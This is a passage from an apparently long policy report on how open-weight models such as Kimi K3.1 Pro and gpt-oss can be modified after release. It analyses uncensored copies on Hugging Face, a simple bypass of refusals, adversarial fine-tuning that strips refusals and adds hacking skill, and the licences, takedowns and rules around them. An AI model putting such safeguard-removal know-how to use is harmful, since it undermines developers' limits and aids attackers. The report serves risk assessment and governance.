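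The filter's effect on buyers of security tools is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a Cyber Index that tests whether a model can find flaws in source code, reproduce them and repair them without breaking the program. It does not require a working exploit. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the index, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. On the part of the index that covers memory errors, it scored 95%, up from 58%. The filter did not stop the model from improving at defensive work, but no one has published the unfiltered version's score on the index, so it is unknown how much defensive ability the filter removed, if any.

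If the index's three parts count equally, K3.1 Pro averaged only about 48% on the other two. Both test finding flaws in ordinary applications, and one also tests repairing them. A security company could reasonably fine-tune the model to find more flaws. This might unintentionally restore some of the exploit skill, since finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it.

Companies that test clients' networks by attacking them are the legitimate users with the clearest reason to want the lost skill itself, because they often have to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Suppose such a company examines 200 flaws a year, all like those in Moonshot's test. The unfiltered model would exploit 181 of them and the released model 162, a difference of 19. If hiring an expert to exploit those 19 costs $1,000 each, restoring the skill is worth $19,000 a year.

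The model's size makes that a poor bargain. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 processors before training begins. Renting the processors for two weeks at $4 an hour each costs about $47,000, and the company also needs engineers and suitable training tasks. Extra attempts or DeepSeek's model would be cheaper. In the earlier comparison's terms, both E and V − E look bad for a single company, and S is close to zero.

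Undoing the filter is more worthwhile for a supplier that can spread the cost over hundreds of clients, or for a criminal group or intelligence agency to which one more working exploit may be worth far more than $1,000. The people with the strongest reason to undo the filter are therefore mostly those it was meant to hinder. Moonshot had released the weights under its own licence by 4 November, and now has no practical way to stop these people from undoing it.

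### A test of recovery

No independent test published by early December appears to measure how easily someone could restore the missing hacking skill. The closest study, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), tests the model's refusals. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but a simple bypass raised that to as much as 99.4%. The bypass gives a user access to the skill the model still has, without restoring what the filter removed.

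A proper test would fine-tune the released model on security material and compare it with the unfiltered version, as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models. Moonshot's test is probably too small for this, because solving one more of its 21 tasks would count as recovering half of the loss. Testers would need about 210 tasks per model to reliably distinguish a model that solves 81.0% from one that solves 90.5%, or somewhat fewer if they compare the models task by task.

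The testers would need to use flaws disclosed after all the training data was collected, and give every model the same tools and number of attempts. They should also fine-tune a copy of the released model on ordinary code alone to find out whether a company could restore the skill by accident. Fine-tuning the unfiltered version on the same security material would show whether the filter still made a difference after that training. The results should include the cost of labour, data and computing.

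Moonshot is better placed to make this comparison than Evo 2's developers were, because it has already trained the unfiltered version. It could let the British and American institutes use that version under controlled conditions and publish only the scores and costs.

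## Modified copies of open-weight models: what the public record shows

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, alter it and publish the result. People mostly do this on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, so its records give the broadest view of what happens to models after release. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), the library held 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February 2026. A repository is a set of files that usually contains one model.

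Many modified copies are ordinary adaptations that evade no limit. The relevant copies are those whose makers have removed the developer's refusals or taught the model something new. Uploaders usually call the first kind "uncensored".

### How copies spread

Modifiers normally fine-tune a company's published model. Some instead merge two or more related models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. In either case, modifiers upload the result under a name that usually includes the original model's name, its size and the change they made.

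Other users often compress the copy so that it runs on an ordinary computer. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. The size of the file in gigabytes is roughly

(parameters in billions × bits per weight) / 8.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many laptops.

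Uploaders can tag a copy with the name of the model it was made from, called its parent, and the kind of change they made. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these tags for 1.86 million models and linked each copy to its parent to form family trees. One tree begins with an IBM model and contains 146 copies over five generations. Eighteen of the copies were made directly from the original, and 13 of those were compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had copies of their own.

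The trees depend on what uploaders choose to declare. If a modifier leaves out the parent, the copy looks like a new model.

### How many copies have lost their refusals

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unsafe", then kept only language models that generate text. A larger successor, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), also searched the accounts of known modifiers. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% of them as false matches.

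| | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Repositories of uncensored models | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Of which compressed copies | At least 47.5% | 67% |
| Accounts | 1,303 | At least 1,055 that modify models and 1,011 that repackage them, with some overlap |
| Most common base models | Llama, about half | Llama and Qwen, about 30% each |

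Each total is less than half a percent of all the models on Hugging Face at the time. The studies differ too much for the gap between their totals to measure growth, and both have errors. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which appears in many ordinary models' descriptions, and 10a Labs never checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement.

Keyword searches also miss copies whose names don't show that they were modified. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls finding these models the biggest barrier to studying them. Lin and colleagues instead started from a small set of known examples and found others through the connections between models. They identified about 11,000, according to 10a Labs. Three different methods gave totals between about 8,600 and 12,200, so the order of magnitude is probably right for models that people share openly.

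Modifiers published about 89 new uncensored originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the increase to a free program that automated the work, which had previously required understanding how language models work internally. The number of accounts producing these models also rose, from about 640 to 1,055, although 61% of the accounts published only one.

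Neither study reports how soon after a model's release a modified copy usually appears. Sokhansanj saw waves of new copies after major releases, and Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families of all kinds grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. One account in 10a Labs' data altered models from 72 families in 79 days, or nearly one family a day. Someone working at that speed could modify a new model within days of its release.

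People who modify models seem to choose base models mainly for their availability and size. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share then varied between 43% and 51%. Most of the Chinese models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs thinks this reflects Qwen's wide use rather than a preference for Chinese models, and several of the most productive accounts still worked mostly with Western ones. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters, which suits a good home graphics card. Most of these users could not run a model as large as K3.1 Pro.

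Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models. Five accounts were responsible for 61% of them. For comparison, one popular Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads.

Uploaders reduce E, the cost of the enhancement in the earlier comparison, to almost nothing for everyone else. Sokhansanj cites a 2024 project that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Someone who downloads a finished copy doesn't pay even that. Supplying such models can also bring in some money. One commercial AI service commissioned its own uncensored model and sells access to it, and other users have repackaged that model 73 times.

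### Restoring access and adding skill

Removing a model's refusals only restores access to what it learned in training, so an uncensored copy still lacks knowledge of any subject the developer filtered out of the training data. Training on new material can add abilities, as when researchers trained protein models on virus data that had been left out.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored copies and five unmodified models. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the uncensored copies with 80.0%. The increase in compliance was smallest for requests for prejudiced content. Bigger copies were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

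The 80.0% figure is not a reliable estimate for uncensored models in general. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family instead of sampling at random, and most of the 20 copies had no matching original in the test. The scores also measure whether a model complied, not whether its answer would have worked, and a small model can agree to write a harmful program but produce one that doesn't run.

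There is less evidence on how uncensored copies perform on ordinary tests. Sokhansanj says they do about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, and cites earlier research that found no substantial loss. But neither Sokhansanj nor 10a Labs ran standard benchmarks on the copies. The closest measurement comes from the unsafe requests, where 3.2% of the copies' responses were empty or nonsensical, compared with none of the unmodified models' responses.

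That is about 32 responses out of 1,000, and one badly damaged copy could account for most of them. If the failures were spread evenly, however, they would matter a good deal to anyone building an agent. A task that needs 20 responses would have a probability of

1 − 0.968²⁰ ≈ 0.48

of including at least one failure.

The share of modified copies that gained a skill is unknown. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) divides Hugging Face downloads by how each model was made. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with further general training for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. Because these categories record only the technique, the first two figures don't measure how many copies gained a skill. A fine-tuned model may have learned medicine, a new tone of voice, or simply to stop refusing requests.

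Modifiers sometimes merge an uncensored model with one that reasons better, to get a model that is both more compliant and more capable. 10a Labs found only 547 merges, about 4% of its collection. Merges may still be the copies most relevant to a developer's limits, but no one has published a comparison of their skills with those of their source models.

### What the record leaves out

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish counts per user, and it provided no download count for 9.7% of Sokhansanj's repositories. A person who keeps the file on a laptop adds one download, while an automated job that fetches the model to a fresh server every day adds 365 a year. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, obtained monthly figures directly from Hugging Face and still found large, unexplained variations in the historical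 data.

The counts can also conflict with each other. Sokhansanj found that compressed copies received only 10.1% of downloads and concluded that people mostly prefer full-size ones. Yet one account had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs describes that account as mainly a repackager of compressed models. Sokhansanj excluded a third of the repositories from the compression analysis because their labels were unclear, which may explain the conflict.

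Private work is missing from the public record altogether, because a bank, a ministry or a criminal group that fine-tunes a model on its own machines has no reason to upload it. Developers cannot monitor these users either, since open-weight models can run offline on a personal computer, as the radio station WYSU (2026) explained.

To learn what people use uncensored models for, 10a Labs looked at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend one. Chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. With help from GPT-5, 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

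Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The number began to climb months before modifiers got their automated program, so a shortage of uncensored models had probably not been limiting it. 10a Labs gives more weight to a separate model library that lets users install a compressed model with one command. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention this library.

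Published code isn't evidence of use, let alone harm. The applications averaged about seven stars on GitHub, where a star is similar to a like, so most probably have few users. Some developers may exaggerate what their programs can do. But people planning serious crimes have good reason not to publish their code, so the most dangerous applications may be missing from the sample.

### Attackers and cheap open models

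Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has better evidence of harm, because it hears from organisations that attackers have targeted. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used automated tools originally written for security testing, and what the NCSC called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API reseller sells access to somebody else's hosted model.

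The tools are a form of scaffold, and the gains the NCSC describes in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* are mostly in speed, persistence and cost. The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they could not already get. It also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

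The NCSC report supports concern about attackers using open models, but it doesn't mention modified copies. Some attackers may have used uncensored models, but others may not have needed to, because Kimi K3 attempted offensive tasks in government tests with its safeguards in place, and simple bypasses work on K3.1 Pro. The report also doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought illicit access to closed ones.

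10a Labs found that developers of the 257 cybersecurity tools on GitHub had similarly added instructions, tools and an interface to existing uncensored models, without training the models further. In both cases, the extra capability seems to come mainly from software around the model, which would remain available even if a library removed every uncensored copy.

### Takedowns and gated downloads

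Anyone can download uncensored models from well-known public sites, as WYSU pointed out, although Representative Andy Ogles said after a demonstration for lawmakers in April 2026 that they were available on "kind of the black market". Because the models are on public sites, Hugging Face can remove them, but it would have to find the copies as well as the originals.

Users had repackaged each uncensored original 2.4 times on average, and the 192 originals from one account about nine times each. Suppose Hugging Face decides to remove such a model and its nine copies, and has a 90% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

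1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The library could use parent tags to remove whole families of models at once, though uploaders might then stop adding the tags. It also has no control over copies on other sites or on people's own computers.

Repackaging is much more concentrated than modification. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs considers them the tightest bottleneck in the supply. Acting against them would affect other users too, because one of the three has published more than 26,000 models, most with their refusals intact. Other people could also compress the originals again.

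One of these accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs says the models remain available elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of them it found or whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account. This single case is weak evidence about takedowns in general, though it fits the expectation that removing one account has little effect.

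Developers can act earlier by gating a model, so that users must log in and accept conditions before they download it. But someone who passes the gate can upload a copy, and Sokhansanj notes that such copies often don't require a login. A gate is more useful for showing that whoever downloaded the original agreed to the terms, which may matter if the developer goes to court.

### Licences that should pass to copies

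A licence can require anyone who shares a copy to pass on its restrictions. Meta's ban on military use of Llama relied on such terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares a modified version to give each recipient the agreement, which prohibits uses such as sexually explicit chatbots.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and copies in 320,065 cases and found that they differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly to looser terms. When a copy of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of legal action. Carelessness is another possible explanation, since many people who modify models put very little work into documentation. A copy's description is on average about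 half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of copies have text marked as generated by software.

Developers drop licence restrictions more often when they build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 136,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, developers had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. When a model had a licence written specifically for AI, which often forbids certain uses, the application also had an AI-specific licence in only 0.4% of cases.

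These figures probably overstate how often programmers break the rules. Programmers may license their own application code freely as long as they pass on the model's terms where required. Many applications also don't include the model. They download it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. A missing licence doesn't prove that anyone used the model for something the licence forbids. The figures do show that a person who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn about the model's restrictions.

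Permissive licences generally require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice, but even these terms often go unmet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found the full licence text in 4.2% of them, compared with 91.9% of applications. If the original model lacks the text, someone modifying it in good faith has no copy to pass on.

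Licence labels can be unfounded. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains and found that in 91,067 of them, about 39%, an item with no known licence led to one with a definite licence. The study recommends that rights holders use contracts or gated access as well as labels, and that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of earlier models. Automatic display would correct honest mistakes with little effort. Jewitt and colleagues found that software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so most conflicts could be resolved without giving up the model.

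### Safety cards

Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe each model in a document called a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety-related content, often no more than a general warning. Only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

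Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it. Most Qwen models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without restricting use. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy can't legally restrict use under this licence. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that users could reach only through a link and weren't clearly told about. Most of these licences depend on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Alibaba would therefore have a weak case against someone who published an uncensored Qwen, even if it could identify them.

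Chae and colleagues propose adding a safety card with three main kinds of information:

- **Heritage:** the models and artificial data that contributed to this one, including any model it imitates.
- **Alignment provenance:** where its safety training came from, and which other systems influenced it.
- **Observed behaviour:** how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse, and the conditions under which its safeguards failed.

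Chae and colleagues would also revise the Apache licence to cover models and their outputs, and make the usage policy part of its legal terms. They would make benchmark scores optional, because they think nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which earlier systems influenced its training.

Such a card would be useful to a deployer who wants the developer's limits to hold. A hospital choosing between compressed copies of the same model could check whether someone had altered the model's refusals. People who want an uncensored model would learn little from the card, since the names of those copies usually indicate the change.

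Chae and colleagues accept that uploaders may report selectively and that lawsuits will rarely be practical. They suggest outside audits, user reports, better visibility for well-documented models and removal of models that people repeatedly misuse. Because they expect information to get lost as people copy models, they also propose cryptographic signatures and machine-readable records that would carry it from one copy to the next. Software already writes part of the model card for many fine-tuned models, so it could also fill in the lineage if the uploader has declared the parent model correctly.

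No one has yet shown that safety cards reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of well-documented and poorly documented models over time, but researchers cannot observe most use of models that run on private computers. It would be easier to test whether companies that see a safety card are better at avoiding copies with altered safeguards than companies that see only an ordinary model card.

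## gpt-oss: testing what others could make of a model before releasing it

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights, and can do little about modified copies once they are in circulation. But before release, it can't yet test the versions other people will make. In 2025, OpenAI tried to get around this problem before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Its researchers made the most dangerous version of the larger model that they could.

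OpenAI limited gpt-oss during training by filtering out some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets, and training the models to refuse unsafe requests. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused such requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify first.

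### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model rated High in biology gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI requires strong safeguards for such a model. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a High rating would have been a strong reason not to publish the weights.

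Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

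OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science questions. The researchers next trained one copy to do biology tasks using a web browser and another to do computer security tasks using a command line. OpenAI has not released either copy.

### What the fine-tuning achieved

The biology copy did well on written knowledge and worse on laboratory problems. The table compares its scores with those of human experts and other models.

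| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts; level with other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two; level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
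| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3; above other open models |

OpenAI's o3, a hosted model rated below High, was the main comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss, o3 is slightly ahead on practical know-how too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

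Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. On the long-answer test, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer.

The researchers trained the security copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It scored slightly higher than the original model on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it remained 3 points behind o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

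Wallace and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to general weaknesses in gpt-oss as an agent. It misjudged time limits, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. In 74% of its attempts it did not try the browser, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Other techniques, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts or choosing among several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

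Repeated attempts were more promising, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine could fail that many times, but on a live system the failures would probably alert the defenders.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. In response, it added the test with unpublished protocols and training data on faulty protocols. It declined to apply best-of-several sampling to every test because it expected little further gain.

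METR (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its public account. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says this did not change its conclusions.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore check much of the experiment, but not how close the result came to stopping the release.

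OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found existing open-weight models that matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so it expected the release to add little risk. It published the weights in August 2025.

### From the study to the release

The first of these arguments is that gpt-oss should be below High because its fine-tuned version was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. But METR points out that o3 was close to the threshold in biology. It had beaten the expert scores in three of four evaluations, all but ProtocolQA, the test on published protocols.

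ProtocolQA has 108 questions. For a score near 50% on a test of that length, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 108) ≈ 0.094,

or 9 points in either direction. A model could fall several points short of the experts partly because of which questions the test happened to include. The second protocol test, on which o3 and gpt-oss also fell short, makes that explanation less likely, but it has only 52 questions. The evidence supports OpenAI's rating without showing that gpt-oss was comfortably below the line.

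The argument from existing open models has a different weakness, which is that it depends on timing. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they roughly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. A few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from them and overestimated the added risk.

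But if every developer compares its model only with those already available, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores no more than 2 points above the best open one. Ten such releases could raise the best score by 20 points, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own release had changed little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

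### How hard OpenAI tried

The experiment went well beyond what an ordinary modifier would do. Few modifiers could match OpenAI's training system, its specialist data or a computing budget of over $1 million. Most of the public copies described in the previous section only remove refusals, which OpenAI did as its first step.

The test was less convincing as an upper limit on what anyone could do. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and that more elaborate tools might have helped. Unlike Maiwald and colleagues, who trained on the missing viral proteins, they also did not train the model on the documents they had filtered out.

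The researchers found that gpt-oss matched o4-mini in biology, although o4-mini's biology data had not been cut in the same way. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. However, a model trained on half of a large body of text may have learned most of what the whole contains, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rarer documents that the weapons filter removed entirely.

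The people who modify a model also far outnumber the OpenAI researchers working on any one release. If 1,000 teams work on a model and each has an independent 1-in-500 chance of finding a much better method than OpenAI's, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. That team can then upload its version for everyone else. METR gives the related example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the weights. OpenAI's review did not cover actors with more resources than its imagined attacker, even those that meant no harm.

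### What modifiers have done since

No published study appears to have tested OpenAI's estimate by repeating the worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss since its release. Work on other open-weight models suggests that OpenAI's cybersecurity result may not hold for people who modify gpt-oss later.

*Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that security fine-tuning raised the scores of three Qwen models on CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which the model must find a flaw in unfamiliar software and produce an input that triggers it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 9.75% to 51.29%, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 29.07% to 50.07%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 54.51% to 63.24%. In *CyberFactory* (2026), a security fine-tune of Qwen 3.5 called OpenAegis scored 28.5 points higher than its base model. With the same scaffold, it also beat Kimi K2.7, another open-weight model, by 6.4 points.

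These gains are far larger than the few points OpenAI achieved. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, which left less room for improvement, and the Qwen model with the highest initial score gained the least. The tests also differ, with one requiring models to trigger flaws in real software and the other to solve competition puzzles.

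Stronger teacher models may explain some of the rest. OpenAI tried training gpt-oss to imitate a precursor of o3 and saw no improvement. Modifiers in 2026 can collect examples from much stronger models that did not exist when OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025. *CyberFactory* kept only the examples that passed an automatic check.

The expertise OpenAI assumed its attacker would have is also getting easier to replace. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that engineering skill is a fragile barrier when AI agents can do more and more of the engineering. The weekend project that fine-tuned Evo 2 with a coding agent is an early example. If the cost of achieving a given result fell threefold each year, an attack that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost about $111,000 in 2027 and $37,000 in 2028. Many more people could then afford the kind of attack that OpenAI imagined a wealthy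 attacker making.

OpenAI cannot recall the weights, so the 2025 test had to take the place of any later ones. But the company may have been fortunate that other developers soon released more capable open models. By July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network, while gpt-oss had failed much smaller exercises. An attacker would now have little reason to choose gpt-oss for hacking. If OpenAI underestimated the model's hacking potential, the harm would mostly have come before those models appeared.

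Hosted models have advanced much further. In 2025 OpenAI judged all its models to be well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates a new model, Astra, as Critical. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In 2025 it was fairly reassuring if an open model was weaker than the best hosted model, but a future open model could be much weaker than Astra and still be dangerous.

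### A standard with a budget and a date

Goemans and colleagues think that a model's absolute maximum capability is becoming too hard to measure. They describe a shift towards a narrower question, which is what an actor with given resources can draw out of the model in a given time. This can be written as C(r, t), the highest capability that someone with resources r can reach within time t of the release. If H is the level at which the model becomes too dangerous, a developer wants

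C(r, t) < H

for every actor it considers realistic. A developer that hosts its model can choose a short t, because it can measure again before the time runs out. One that publishes the weights has to choose a t that covers the whole period in which the model could still add to the danger.

OpenAI's experiment estimated C for an attacker with a seven-figure budget and the methods of mid-2025. The estimate is a lower bound because better methods might have achieved more. Wallace and colleagues specify the attacker's skills and money but not a time period. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, under six headings that include finances, prior knowledge and time horizon. This would make it harder to choose an attacker who happens to fail.

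To allow for later progress, a developer can also require its own fine-tuned version to stay some distance below H, but it is hard to decide how far. A margin of 15 points on CyberGym would have covered the smallest of the three Qwen gains but not the other two. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for gains from extra computation, where researchers have found some regular trends. They are less hopeful about forecasting gains from new scaffolds and secret data.

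### Safety frameworks

AI companies' safety policies rarely explain the basis for their safety margins clearly enough for outsiders to check it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same.

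Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. People outside a company can't interpret a margin if they don't know what it is measured from, and METR had much the same problem with OpenAI's High threshold. These scores apply to written commitments, but a company may do more than it commits to in writing. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

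In the newer *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out recommendations from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They write that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "should be treated as a necessary step" before an open-weight release. They want developers to judge a model by what someone with ample resources could get out of it by modifying it, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a hosted model. They would accept full release only if the risk from uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies were acceptable.

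This goes further than OpenAI's experiment by making it a general expectation. But Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend an overall judgement that weighs the model's abilities, its likely users and its surroundings against society's capacity to cope. A developer under commercial pressure could reach almost any conclusion that way. They also recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones, but this advice looks less safe now that the best closed model is rated Critical.

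### Open-weight releases in 2026

Public accounts of prominent 2026 releases do not show that tests like OpenAI's have become routine. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version, which measured the effect of its filter but not what someone modifying the model could restore. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this staged release as an example for others to follow, but they do not say in their description of it whether the evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

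Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, and tests by outside companies. According to its summary, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues criticised this sort of figure because it describes only the released version of a model. Neither the summary nor the headings of the safety chapter mention a version that Reflection fine-tuned to do harm.

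A developer of Reflection AI's size could probably afford the test. The company ran one stage of Beam's training on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. If they ran continuously, that is roughly 7 million processor-hours, or $28 million at $4 an hour. An attack test costing $1 million, the bottom of OpenAI's seven-figure range, would have added less than 4% to the cost of that stage, and one costing nearly $10 million would have added about a third. Specialist data and people who can judge the answers may be harder to find than computing power. OpenAI had built biology datasets with outside experts over several years of testing, but a company releasing its first open-weight model might have to start from nothing.

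## The European Union's compute threshold for companies that modify models

OpenAI chose to test how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss. The European Union's AI Act requires some testing of this kind, but mainly from the company that trained the original model. A company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its further training uses enough compute, usually more than a third of what the original developer used. Restoring a filtered skill or removing refusals normally takes far less.

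### Model providers and system providers

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider is the person or organization that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether free or for a fee.

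According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The information for other companies must include the acceptable use policy, so these companies should at least learn what the developer forbids. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

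Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties and no open-source exemption. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must run adversarial tests on the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

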